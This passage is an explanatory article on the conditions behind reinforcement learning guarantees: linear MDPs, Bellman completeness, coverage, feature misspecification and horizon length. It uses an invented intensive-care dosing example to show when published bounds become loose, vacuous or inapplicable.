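# When reinforcement learning guarantees are used outside their assumptions: wrong features, long horizons and thin data

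## What do reinforcement learning guarantees promise, and on what conditions?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, picks an action, receives a number that scores the result, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on its choice. Engineers have used the method to play Go, control robots and fine-tune language models. Theorists have studied how much data such a program needs before its decisions come close to the best possible ones. Their theorems apply only when the process and the data meet certain conditions. If a condition fails, a program that plays a game may lose some matches, but a treatment rule learned from patient records could harm patients.

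### A patient, a dose and a value

Suppose a doctor in intensive care resets the dose of a patient's blood-pressure drug every four hours. The *state* is the patient's condition at each decision, simplified here to "low pressure" or "steady pressure". The *action* is a small or a large dose. The *reward* is 1 for each four-hour block that begins with steady pressure and 0 otherwise. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions, which is 6 for one day of treatment. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the dose in each state, and its *value* is the average total reward from following it, here between 0 and 6. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

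Now some invented numbers. At low pressure, a large dose restores steady pressure by the next decision with probability 0.8, a small dose with probability 0.5. At steady pressure, a small dose keeps things steady with probability 0.9, a large one with probability 0.6. The *Q-function* gives the total reward to expect from a given state and action onwards, if one follows a given policy afterwards. For the best policy one computes it backwards. At the sixth decision nothing follows, so steady pressure is worth 1 and low pressure 0. At the fifth, a large dose at low pressure is worth 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and a small dose 0.5, while a small dose at steady pressure is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. At the fourth, a large dose at low pressure is worth 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.68, a small one 1.35. Each line applies the same rule, the *Bellman equation*:

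Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + the average, over next states s′, of the largest Q_{h+1}(s′, a′)

Here h counts the decisions, r is the reward, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. A Bellman backup applies the right-hand side once to a function.

Two states and two doses fit in a table with four cells. A real patient's state consists of dozens of readings, and hardly any two patients share the same state, so no hospital could fill the table. The learner has to use regression to generalize from one patient to others who are similar. Most of the guarantees' conditions arise from this step.

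### Two forms of guarantee

A *regret* bound limits the total loss during learning. If the learner treats K patients in turn with policies π₁ to π_K, its regret is the best policy's value minus the value of the policy it used, summed over all K patients. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved a well-known bound of this form for LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that runs a regression at each step and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. With d features, H decisions per patient and T = KH decisions in total, the regret is at most of the order of √(d³H³T). This grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero as K increases, though many early patients may still be treated badly.

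A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy learned after N episodes has a value within ε of the best. Steier's (2025) survey of such theorems, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends this form where mistakes have serious consequences, as in clinical trials or driving. One can turn a regret bound into a PAC bound by running K episodes and then picking one of the K policies at random. The chosen policy's expected loss is the regret divided by K, which is √(d³H⁴/K), and this falls to ε once K reaches about d³H⁴/ε². Jin and colleagues state this conversion only for a fixed starting state and only with constant probability. A PAC bound on the final policy also does not limit the harm done during the first N episodes. A stronger version, uniform-PAC, limits the number of episodes in which the policy is more than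 ε worse than the best, for every ε at once, and it implies a regret bound.

Both forms of guarantee are conditional. The theorem of Jin and colleagues begins "Under Assumption A", where Assumption A is that the process is a linear MDP in the features supplied. The probability 1 − δ also depends on that assumption. It accounts for the chance of an unlucky run of patients but not for the chance that the features are wrong. A δ of 0.01 therefore justifies 99 per cent confidence in the policy only if the assumption holds.

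### What the features have to do

A *feature map* φ turns each state and action into d numbers: blood pressure, heart rate, the dose, perhaps the dose times the heart rate. In a *linear MDP* two things are exactly linear in those numbers:

r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩ and P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩

The angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". The learner must have φ but doesn't need to know the weights θ and μ. The equation for the transition probabilities P is the harder one to satisfy, because it requires the probability of every possible next state, meaning every complete set of readings four hours later, to be a weighted sum of the same d features. Jin and colleagues concede that this "could be strong in practice". Any finite process can be made a linear MDP by giving every pair of state and dose its own feature, but the toy patient then needs four features, and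 a real one needs more than any data set could support.

Substituting the two equations into the Bellman equation gives ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h + Σ μ_h(s′)V(s′)⟩, where V(s′) is the value assigned to the next state. This expression is linear in φ for any V. This strong condition therefore ensures that every policy has a linear Q-function and that the backup of any function is linear.

*Realisability* requires much less than *Bellman completeness*. It requires only that the learner can represent the right answer, for instance that the best policy's Q-function is linear, whereas Bellman completeness requires that the backup of every linear function is also linear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains in a footnote that realisability concerns the answer, while completeness concerns the intermediate targets that the algorithm computes on its way there. Realisability and well-spread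 data are enough for ordinary regression, but in reinforcement learning the algorithm never observes the answer. It regresses on its own estimate from one step later, so errors can compound.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) restates a 1996 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that this kind of repeated regression can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a single feature that expresses the true value perfectly. A two-state example shows why. The feature equals 1 in state A and 2 in state B, all rewards are zero, and every action leads to B. The true value is therefore zero everywhere, which a weight of zero expresses exactly. Suppose the current estimate has a slightly wrong weight w. B then appears to be worth 2w, and since both states lead to B, the backup assigns 2w to both. The learner can only represent values in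 the ratio 1 to 2, so the regression returns the closest fit, which has weight 1.2w if there are equally many records from A and B. The error grows by a fifth with each step, so after eighteen steps, or three days of four-hourly doses, it is about 27 times as large.

Completeness fails in this process because of the feature. A learner restricted to the zero function would satisfy completeness, since the backup of zero is zero, but adding the feature breaks it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the blog essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* both object to completeness because adding features can break it. In most of statistics, by contrast, a richer model fits at least as well as a poorer one.

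| Condition | What must be exactly linear in the features | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Rewards, and the probability of every next state | Implies all the conditions below |
| Bellman completeness | The backup of every linear function | Implies that the best policy's Q-function is linear |
| Realisability for every policy | The Q-function of every policy | Neither implies completeness nor follows from it |
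| Realisability for the best policy | One Q-function | Follows from each condition above, implies none of them |

Completeness is strictly more general than the linear MDP. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, point out that it also covers the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model of control theory. Jin and colleagues proved that under a slightly stronger condition, where backups stay linear under every policy and not just when the learner picks the best next action, the transition probabilities must be linear. Their proof needs finitely many states, each offering two actions with different features. The overlap of completeness with realisability for every policy is slightly larger than the linear MDP, although Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, draws the two as identical. For example, if all rewards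 are equal and the only feature is a constant, every value and every backup is constant, so both conditions hold whatever the transition probabilities are.

Proofs show that realisability by itself guarantees little. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that every policy has a linear Q-function and that the data spread over the feature directions as evenly as possible. For a single decision, these assumptions make ordinary least squares accurate with a modest sample. For H decisions, they constructed processes in which any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With ten features, that is about 16,000 records for six decisions and nearly four trillion for eighteen. These are worst cases, and a given hospital ward may be far easier. But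 a guarantee has to cover every process that meets its assumptions, so no theorem can guarantee success from these assumptions alone with a realistic amount of data. The difficulty remains when the algorithm learns by trial. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) collects exponential lower bounds for settings where only the best policy's Q-function is linear, some of which hold even when the best action beats the others by a clear margin.

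### Learning by trial and learning from records

LSVI-UCB learns *online*, choosing doses, observing the results and adjusting. Its theorem contains no condition on the data because the algorithm generates its own, with a bonus that directs it towards whatever it has rarely tried. On a ward, this means experimenting on patients. Jiang and Xie argue for *offline* learning where people are part of the environment, because accurate simulators are then hard to build and early mistakes have consequences. An offline algorithm learns from records of decisions that somebody else has already made.

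An offline learner cannot try a dose that is missing from the records, so its guarantees also require *coverage*, meaning that the data must adequately represent the states and actions that would arise under the target policy, the one to be deployed. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient C, which is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the target policy would produce that combination to how often it appears in the data. If a learned policy would give a large dose at low pressure in 40 per cent of all decisions, and the doctors on record did so in 2 per cent, C is at least 20. If the doctors never did so, C is infinite.

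The coverage condition comes in several strengths. All-policy coverage requires a bounded C for every possible policy. Che calls this fairly strong and hard to satisfy. Spreading the data evenly over all states and actions would achieve it, but C would then grow with the number of states. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data contain what one policy, usually the best one, would do. For linear features, a still milder measure depends on whether the data reach all the directions in feature space that the policy uses. Jiang and Xie note that this measure can be finite even where C is infinite. The regression then infers the effect of an untried dose from doses that doctors did try, and the quality of the features limits how good that inference can be.

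Guarantees need conditions on both the features and the data's coverage, and fewer combinations suffice than one might expect. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025) studied the case where every policy has a linear Q-function and the data cover every policy. Learning is then feasible if the records are whole patient histories. If they are unconnected single steps, an earlier lower bound shows that the sample size must grow with the number of states.

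Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a realisable best Q-function, Bellman completeness and coverage of the best policy are not together sufficient for offline learning with general function classes. Their learner has only four candidate functions, yet the data it needs can grow with the number of states when the best and second-best actions are nearly tied. The data narrow down the value function well enough but do not determine which policy is safe to deploy. Pessimistic value iteration, an offline method that lowers its value estimates where the data leave them uncertain, needs coverage of only a single policy, but its guarantee assumes a linear MDP.

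### Citing a theorem whose conditions fail

Someone who wants to reassure a hospital or a regulator can cite one of these theorems without checking its conditions, or while knowing that they fail. Steier's ethics statement calls this "misapplication of guarantees outside their assumptions" and treats it as the main ethical risk of the whole literature. Steier writes that invoking a linear-MDP bound with misspecified features, or deploying an offline policy under poor coverage, can harm users. The statement describes no incident, so it is a theorist's warning and not evidence that the harm has occurred. Steier also proposes diagnostic tests to run before anyone relies on a bound.

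This slip is easy to make, and Steier's own survey contains a small example. Its introduction credits Jin and colleagues with a bound "under linear realizability", but the theorem requires a linear MDP, as the survey's later formal definition makes clear. A reader who took the phrase in its ordinary sense would conclude that the bound only needs the best policy's Q-function to be linear, which is exactly the setting where the exponential lower bounds apply.

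People make three different complaints about bounds, one of which is that they are *loose*. In the earlier dosing problem, with ten features, six decisions and K patients, the formula from the regret bound limits the average loss to √(1,296,000/K) if we set the constants and logarithms that the theory leaves out to 1. For a million patients, that limit is 1.14 out of a possible 6. If the learned policies actually lose 0.1 on average, the bound is loose. It is still true and usable, and a sharper proof might improve it.

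For 10,000 patients the same formula gives a bound of 11.4. No policy can lose more than 6, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true even of a policy that chooses doses at random. Under these simplifications, the bound falls below 6 only with more than 36,000 patients. Steier gives an offline example where a C of 10,000 makes the bound vacuous even with five features. That result also depends on the number of records, but few hospitals could supply enough to change it.

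A bound that does not apply is a worse problem, because the calculation looks the same as when it does. Suppose that the drug's effect rises gently up to some dose and steeply beyond it, and that no feature captures the bend. The formula still gives 1.14 for a million patients, but the true average loss could be 3. That would not contradict the theorem, because its assumption is false. Adding more patients drives the computed figure towards zero, but the error from the missing feature may not shrink. Steier describes such bounds as "not merely loose"; they can give false confidence in a policy that performs poorly. The remedy is either better features or a different theorem that allows for the error.

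A violated condition does not prove that a policy is bad, because the conditions are sufficient for good performance and in most cases nobody has shown them to be necessary. Programs built on large neural networks have learned to play games extremely well, although nobody has established completeness for them. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes theory as "at odds with RL practice" for this reason, and lists as an open problem whether online learning needs completeness at all. A dosing policy that no theorem covers may still treat patients well, but someone would have to show that by other means.

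## What happens to the linear-MDP bound when the features are slightly wrong?

Alongside their bound for exact linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues proved a second theorem that allows the features to be slightly wrong. It covers the same algorithm, LSVI-UCB, with a larger exploration bonus. The error in the features adds a fixed amount to the bound on average loss per patient. This amount depends on the size of the error, the number of features and, most of all, the horizon. With ten features and three days of four-hourly doses, an error of one percentage point in the probabilities of the next state is enough to make the bound vacuous. The added amount is this large because of how the algorithm uses information from one patient to treat another.

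### How LSVI-UCB chooses a dose

The name stands for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Suppose the algorithm has treated k − 1 patients and patient k arrives. Before choosing any dose, it works backwards from decision H to decision 1 and fits one regression for each. The earlier patients are the data points. For each of them the regression target is the reward at decision h plus the largest estimated value in the state that came next, which the regression for decision h + 1 has already supplied. The algorithm finds the weights w that minimise

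Σ (target − ⟨w, φ⟩)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the earlier patients. The last term is the ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small while patients are few, and Jin and colleagues set λ to 1. The solution is w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ · target. Here Λ = Σ φφᵀ + λI is a d × d matrix that records how often each feature has occurred, alone and together with the others.

A fitted line is a poor guide to doses that few patients have received. The algorithm therefore scores each dose as

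Q_h(s, a) = ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩ + β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), capped at H

The square root can be written as 1/√m, where m is the effective number of earlier observations in the direction of φ(s, a). If every pair of state and dose has its own feature, m is the number of times that pair has occurred, plus one. The multiplier β is of the order of dH. For the two-state patient of the previous section, with four features and six decisions, β is about 24, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bonus alone then keeps a dose at the maximum score of 6 until at least fifteen patients have received it in the same state at the same decision.

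The algorithm then gives patient k the highest-scoring dose at each decision. It never randomises, and all its exploration comes from the bonus. After the last decision, it adds the new observations to the data and recomputes the scores for the next patient.

The proof of the regret bound depends on optimism, which means that every score is at least the true value of the best policy. The bonus is large enough to ensure this with high probability. The loss on patient k is then at most the amount by which the algorithm overestimated the value of its own policy, which is roughly twice the sum of the bonuses along the patient's path. A dose with a large bonus may turn out badly, but giving it raises m and shrinks the bonus. At any one decision, the factors 1/√m sum to at most about √(dK) over K patients. Multiplying by β ≈ dH and by the H decisions gives √(d³H⁴K), which equals the theorem's √(d³H³T)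 because T = KH.

### Where the proof needs linearity

To predict what a dose will do to patient k from what other doses did to other people, the regression takes a weighted sum over the earlier patients. An earlier patient with features φ_τ receives the weight φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ_τ, which is large if that patient resembled the present one and can be negative. Apart from random noise, the prediction for the next state is therefore

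Σ φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ_τ · P(· | s_τ, a_τ)

In a linear MDP, each of those probabilities equals φ_τᵀμ, with the same μ for every patient, so the sum becomes φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (Σ φ_τφ_τᵀ) μ. The matrix in brackets is Λ without its small ridge term. It therefore nearly cancels Λ⁻¹, leaving approximately φ(s, a)ᵀμ, which is the probability of the next state for the present patient and dose.

Without linearity nothing cancels, and the weighted sum need not be the transition law of any patient. Jin and colleagues note that their proof still holds under a somewhat weaker assumption, which requires the average next-state value to be linear in the features only for the value functions the algorithm can produce. Those functions include the bonus and the cap, so the condition is still demanding.

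### The theorem for approximately linear processes

The second theorem assumes that some linear MDP lies within ζ of the true process. For every state, dose and decision, the reward may differ from the linear formula by at most ζ, and the distribution of the next state by at most ζ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so with ζ = 0.01 the linear formula may put the chance of steady pressure at 0.81 when it is really 0.80. Measuring one such probability with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 6,400 observations of the same state and dose.

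An algorithm designed for a linear MDP "could break down entirely" on a process that is not linear, as Jin and colleagues write. They prevent this by enlarging the multiplier for patient k to a constant times (d√ι + ζ√(kd))H, where ι = log(2dT/p) and p is the permitted probability of failure. The total regret is then at most of the order of

√(d³H³Tι²) + ζdHT√ι

Dividing the bound by K, the number of patients, and leaving out logarithms gives a bound on the average loss per patient of √(d³H⁴/K) + ζdH². Only the first term shrinks as the number of patients grows.

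A single dosing decision shows why more data does not remove the second term. Suppose doses of 1, 2 and 3 units restore steady pressure with probabilities 0.50, 0.62 and 0.60. The features are a constant and the dose, so the learner can only fit a straight line. If equally many patients received each dose, least squares predicts 0.52, 0.57 and 0.62, and the learner chooses 3 units. The best dose is 2 units, so each patient's probability of regaining steady pressure is 0.02 lower than it could be. A million more patients in the same proportions would narrow the error bars but give the same line.

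Random noise has no fixed sign, so over m observations it mostly cancels and leaves an error of about 1/√m. The misfit of a line may not cancel, because it can be positive wherever the regression weight is positive and negative wherever the weight is negative. Jin and colleagues show that even in this worst case, if no target is off by more than B, the prediction is off by at most B√(dk/m). When the data spread evenly over the features, m is about k/d in every direction, so the limit is Bd. Here B is about Hζ, because an error of ζ in the probabilities can shift an estimated future value of up to H by that much. The prediction can therefore be off by about Hζd at each of the H decisions, which adds up to ζdH².

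### Three days of doses

For d = 10 and H = 18, the added loss per patient is 3,240 times ζ. If ζ is 0.01, the added loss is 32.4, but the total reward per patient is at most 18, so the bound is vacuous for any number of patients. It becomes informative only when ζ is below 1/(dH), here about 0.0056, so the features have to predict every event in the next four hours to within roughly half a percentage point. If ζ is 0.001, the added loss is 3.24, or 18 per cent of the largest possible reward.

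The two terms of the bound are equal at K = d/ζ², whatever the horizon. That is 100,000 patients for ζ = 0.01 and 10 million for ζ = 0.001. Beyond that, more patients mostly reduce the term that is already smaller. The number of patients needed to make the first term small depends on the horizon, which the next section covers.

These figures leave out a factor of √ι, where ι is a logarithm that increases with the number of patients. For a million patients and a failure probability of 0.01, this factor is about 4.9, which increases 3.24 to 16. Because the factor keeps growing, the bound on the average loss eventually gets worse as data accumulate. Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, call such bounds asymptotically trivial because they eventually exceed the most that any policy can lose per episode.

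The bound is only an upper limit on the loss. A patient treated by LSVI-UCB with ζ = 0.001 may lose less than 3.24, and in the three-dose example the loss was smaller than 0.035, the error of the best straight line. Whether the limit is too high depends on how much loss wrong features can make unavoidable.

### One good action among nearly orthogonal ones

Simon Du, Sham Kakade, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang addressed this question in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), using a fact about high-dimensional space. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. A standard calculation with random signs shows that there are at least e^(dε²/4) unit vectors whose inner products with one another are at most ε. For 1,000 features and ε = 0.3, that is more than five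 billion vectors.

We can give each of five billion actions one of these vectors as its features. One action has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. A linear function whose weights are the good action's own feature vector predicts exactly 1 for that action and between −0.3 and 0.3 for each of the others, so it fits every reward to within 0.3. But the learner doesn't know those weights. Each trial of a bad action returns 0 and rules out only that action, so the learner has to search through billions of them.

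The same trick works with a sequence of decisions. Suppose a patient's state is the full list of doses so far, there are two doses to choose from at each decision, and only one of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible lists of 18 doses leads to recovery. About 560 features are enough to give all these lists nearly orthogonal vectors, and the best policy's Q-function is then within 0.3 of linear at every decision. The learner still can't find the right list except by trying one after another. *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) summarises the general result that an error of order √(H/d) can force a learner to use on the order of 2^H samples, even with a simulator that lets it start from any state.

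This does not contradict the theorem of Jin and colleagues, because the two results measure error differently. Du and co-authors allow the value function to be off by ε at each state and dose, while Jin and colleagues use total variation, which adds up the errors over all possible next states. In the dosing tree, a linear formula for the next state would give the correct successor a weight of 1 and each of up to hundreds of thousands of wrong successors a weight of up to 0.3. The total error is far above 1, so the tree is far from a linear MDP.

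Two replies narrowed the result: *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Benjamin Van Roy and Shi Dong, 2019) and *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz, 2020). Both show that the search becomes exponential only if the loss must be much smaller than ε√d. A modest number of samples is enough to achieve a loss of that order. In the example with five billion actions, ε√d is 9.5. No action has a reward above 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, and the good action remains hard to find. If the error falls below 1/√d, about 0.03, the guaranteed loss drops below 1 and the learner can find the good action.

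Lattimore and co-authors reach ε√d by choosing which state-action pairs to observe. They select a small set whose features point as evenly as possible in all directions, called a G-optimal design. The regression then predicts every other pair as a weighted sum of these observations, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most √d. If each observation is off by at most ε, the prediction is off by at most ε√d. The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which a hospital ward cannot do with patients.

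Given the hardness result, a learner that knows only that the best policy's Q-function is close to linear is unlikely to learn efficiently. The exponential lower bounds in the previous section hold even when that function is exactly linear. Jin and colleagues list earlier positive results that don't assume a linear MDP, but these require deterministic or nearly deterministic transitions. The dosing tree is deterministic, so if the features expressed its Q-function exactly, those earlier methods would find the right list of doses in a number of episodes that grows with the number of features and decisions. With an error of 0.3, the number rises to the order of 2^H. Real patients respond to doses partly at random, so the earlier results don't guarantee efficient learning for them even if the features are exact.

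### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

The hidden-action construction also limits what a cleverer version of LSVI-UCB could achieve. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, studied a broader class of processes than approximately linear MDPs. Their measure of misspecification is the inherent Bellman error I, which is the largest distance between the backup of a linear function and the nearest linear function. It is zero exactly when Bellman completeness holds. With d features at each decision and values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, their algorithm ELEANOR has a regret of at most the order of

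dH√K + H√d · I · K

They also proved a matching lower bound. For some processes with inherent Bellman error I, every algorithm has regret of at least this order once K is large enough, so no algorithm can remove the factor √d in general.

ELEANOR avoids bonuses because they make the estimated value function non-linear. That is harmless in a linear MDP, where the backup of any function is linear. But a small inherent Bellman error guarantees nothing about functions outside the linear class, so if LSVI-UCB is run under this weaker assumption, its errors may grow exponentially from one decision to the next. ELEANOR instead searches jointly for weights at all H decisions that keep every estimate linear and make the estimated value of the patient's starting state optimistic. Zanette and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this search, so for more than one decision ELEANOR is a proof of what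 can be achieved with the data, not yet a practical method.

Vial and colleagues found an algorithm with explicit steps, Sup-LSVI-UCB, that reduces the added loss for approximately linear MDPs from ζdH² to ζ√d·H², up to logarithms. The remaining gap concerns the horizon. The lower bound of Zanette and colleagues comes from stringing together H separate one-step problems, in which a mistake at one decision has no effect on the next. An approximately linear MDP can contain such a string, and there the unavoidable loss is of order ζ√d·H. Vial and colleagues report that Lattimore and co-authors conjecture the square of the horizon to be necessary in the closely related setting with discounted rewards. For d = 10 and H = 18, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out, the figures per patient are:

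| ζ | Bound for LSVI-UCB (ζdH²) | Bound for Sup-LSVI-UCB (ζ√d·H²) | Unavoidable in the worst case (ζ√d·H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32.4 | 10.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.24 | 1.02 | 0.057 |
| 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

With the better algorithm, the bound for ζ = 0.01 is no longer vacuous, but it still permits a loss of 10.2 out of 18, which is too large to reassure most hospitals. The last column gives the worst case over processes. Zanette and colleagues expect smaller losses on problems not designed to defeat the learner, but they offer no theorem for such problems. To use a smaller figure than the table's, someone would have to show that the ward's errors are benign.

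### When nobody knows ζ

LSVI-UCB is also hard to use in practice, because its enlarged bonus contains ζ, which the user must supply but cannot determine from the data in advance. A guess that is too low removes the protection. Vial and colleagues cite a result of Lattimore and co-authors that the one-decision version, run without the correction, can have regret proportional to K, with no factor of ζ to reduce it.

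Sup-LSVI-UCB, from Vial and colleagues, does not need to know the misspecification level ζ. To see why for a single decision, consider a learner that experiments with doses until its statistical uncertainty falls below some threshold, then always gives the dose with the best estimate. If the threshold is far above ζ, the learner stops too early and settles for a mediocre dose. A threshold far below ζ makes it keep experimenting long after it can learn anything more from the features, so patients keep getting worse doses than necessary. Sup-LSVI-UCB instead runs a series of these learners with thresholds ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Each discards only the doses that look clearly worse than the best, by about its own threshold, and passes the rest to the next. The learners with very small thresholds still experiment for a long time, but only among doses that are already nearly as good as the best. For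 longer horizons, the algorithm repeats this elimination at each decision and combines it with the backward regressions of LSVI-UCB.

The user can also set a tolerance below which the algorithm stops refining. With a fixed tolerance, memory and computing time per patient stay bounded, and the average loss no longer grows with the logarithm of K, but the long-run loss then depends on the tolerance or ζ, whichever is larger.

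Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the definition of ζ. The theorem of Jin and colleagues requires the features to be accurate for every state and dose, including conditions that almost no patient develops. Li and Yang require the error to be small only on average over the states that a policy reaches, and allow large errors elsewhere. Their regret bound is a polynomial in d and H times (√K + Kζ). It extends to function classes beyond linear ones, and a version of the method works when ζ is unknown. Their headline result doesn't specify the polynomial, so it can't be compared with the figures in the table. If the features are badly wrong for one patient in a thousand, the average error and average loss are both small, but that rare patient may get the wrong treatment every time.

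More data do remove the loss when the features' error is small enough relative to the gap between actions. Let Δ be the smallest difference in value between the best action and any worse action, over all states and decisions. An estimate that is off by much less than Δ still ranks the best action first, so the learner still chooses it. Zhang and colleagues used this fact to design an algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, that doesn't need to know ζ. If ζ is below the order of Δ/(√d·H²), then with high probability the total regret over any number of episodes is at most of the order of d³H⁵/Δ. The average loss per patient then tends to zero even though the features are wrong. For a single decision, they note, such a constant bound is possible if and only if the misspecification is small enough relative to the gap. In the three-dose example, the gap between the two best doses was 0.02 and the error of the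 best line was 0.035, so the loss persisted.

The condition is strict at realistic horizons. The two-state patient's smallest gap, Δ, is 0.3, which is large, yet with d = 10 and H = 18, ζ would still have to be below 0.0003. The constant limit on total regret is then about 6.3 billion, equal to the entire reward of 350 million patients. In practice, two doses are often almost equally good for some patient, which makes Δ tiny and the condition even stricter, although choosing the worse dose barely reduces that patient's reward.

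### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models often train with a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. The learner maximises the reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its choice probabilities are from those of a reference policy. A small η keeps the learner close to the reference. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) studies this objective. The error ζ adds on the order of ηH³ζ² to the loss per episode, so halving ζ cuts the addition to a quarter.

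The error is squared because the KL-penalized objective is almost flat near its maximum, so a small shift in the policy's probabilities lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. The best policy under the penalty chooses each action with a probability proportional to the reference probability times e^(ηQ), so a small error in Q shifts these probabilities only slightly. A greedy learner that slightly misjudges two doses may instead switch entirely from one to the other.

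The improvement is smaller than it looks, because ζ here measures the error of a backup in units of reward. Over 18 decisions, an error of 0.001 in the next-state probabilities can shift a backup by up to about 0.018, and the added loss is then 1.9η. For an error of 0.01, the added loss is 189η. With η = 1, the first loss lies between the table's entries for the two algorithms, and the second is vacuous. The comparison is also loose, since Hong and colleagues measure regret against the best policy under the penalised objective, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. If the reference policy were current clinical practice, a small η would limit both how much a wrong feature could harm patients and how much the learner could improve on that practice. The bonus in their algorithm again contains ζ, so a user who doesn't know ζ has to run several copies with different guesses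 under a procedure that selects among them. They also caution that a KL penalty may fail to protect the learner when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare.

### Safety constraints on the same features

A hospital may care less about average reward than about never giving a dangerous dose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sanae Amani, Christos Thrampoulidis and Lin Yang, 2021) studies a setting where each state-action pair has an unknown safety cost that must stay below a known threshold at every decision, including during learning. Its algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, starts from an action known to be safe in each state. It estimates the costs by regression on the features and considers only actions whose entire confidence interval lies below the threshold. With high probability it never violates the constraint, and its regret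 is of the same order as LSVI-UCB's, multiplied by a constant that depends on how far the known safe action's cost is below the threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the process is a linear MDP and that the cost is exactly linear in the features. Suppose the cost is the probability of a dangerous heart rhythm, and the highest allowed risk is 0.10. Doses of 1, 2 and 3 units carry risks of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, but a dose of 4 units carries a risk of 0.15. The three safe doses lie on a straight line, which predicts 0.08 for 4 units. As more patients receive the lower doses, the confidence interval around 0.08 narrows until it lies entirely below 0.10, and the algorithm then allows the 4-unit dose. Data from that dose would eventually correct the line, but only after patients had received it.

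A regret bound can account for a small error by adding a term in ζ, but a guarantee of no violations cannot. One could lower the threshold by the largest error the regression might make, which would protect patients but exclude some safe doses. The size of that margin depends on ζ for the cost function. Methods that work without knowing ζ learn from the consequences of their choices, so here they would learn from the violations that the constraint is meant to prevent.

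## How does the length of the decision sequence change what a bound is worth?

The three-day example has a horizon of 18 because the doctor resets the dose every four hours. If the doctor reset it every hour, the horizon would be 72. The LSVI-UCB bound would then require 16 times as many patients to guarantee the same percentage loss, although the illness and the drug are the same.

### How errors accumulate

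LSVI-UCB fits the last decision first, and the regression for each earlier decision uses the estimate for the following decision as its target. If the regression for decision 18 overestimates the value of a state by 0.1, the target for decision 17 is 0.1 too high for every patient who went on to that state. The regression for decision 17 then adds its own error, so by decision 1 the estimate may contain 18 errors. These errors only add up in a linear MDP, but they can multiply without Bellman completeness.

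Each error also grows with the horizon. The value of the remaining steps can lie anywhere between 0 and H, so an average over m patients may be off by about H/√m. The H errors sum to about H²/√m, and keeping that sum below ε takes about H⁴/ε² patients. This is why H⁴ appears in d³H⁴/ε², the number of patients implied by the regret bound of Jin and colleagues.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because a patient's expected total cannot vary across the whole range at every decision. Suppose a coin toss at the first decision settles whether the patient collects all 18 points or none. That step has a variance of 81, but the later steps have none. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variances of the H steps add up to at most H² on average, rather than H³. The average variance per step is then at most H, and the errors sum to √(H³/m).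 For a table with S states and A actions, the best algorithms therefore need on the order of SAH³/ε² patients.

Steier calls the step from H³ to H⁴ "a genuine cost of function approximation". Jin and colleagues had suspected their exploration bonus instead, since it allows for the full range from 0 to H at every decision. They were right. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the variance at each step and give noisier observations less weight in the regression. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, has a regret of at most the order of

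d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸

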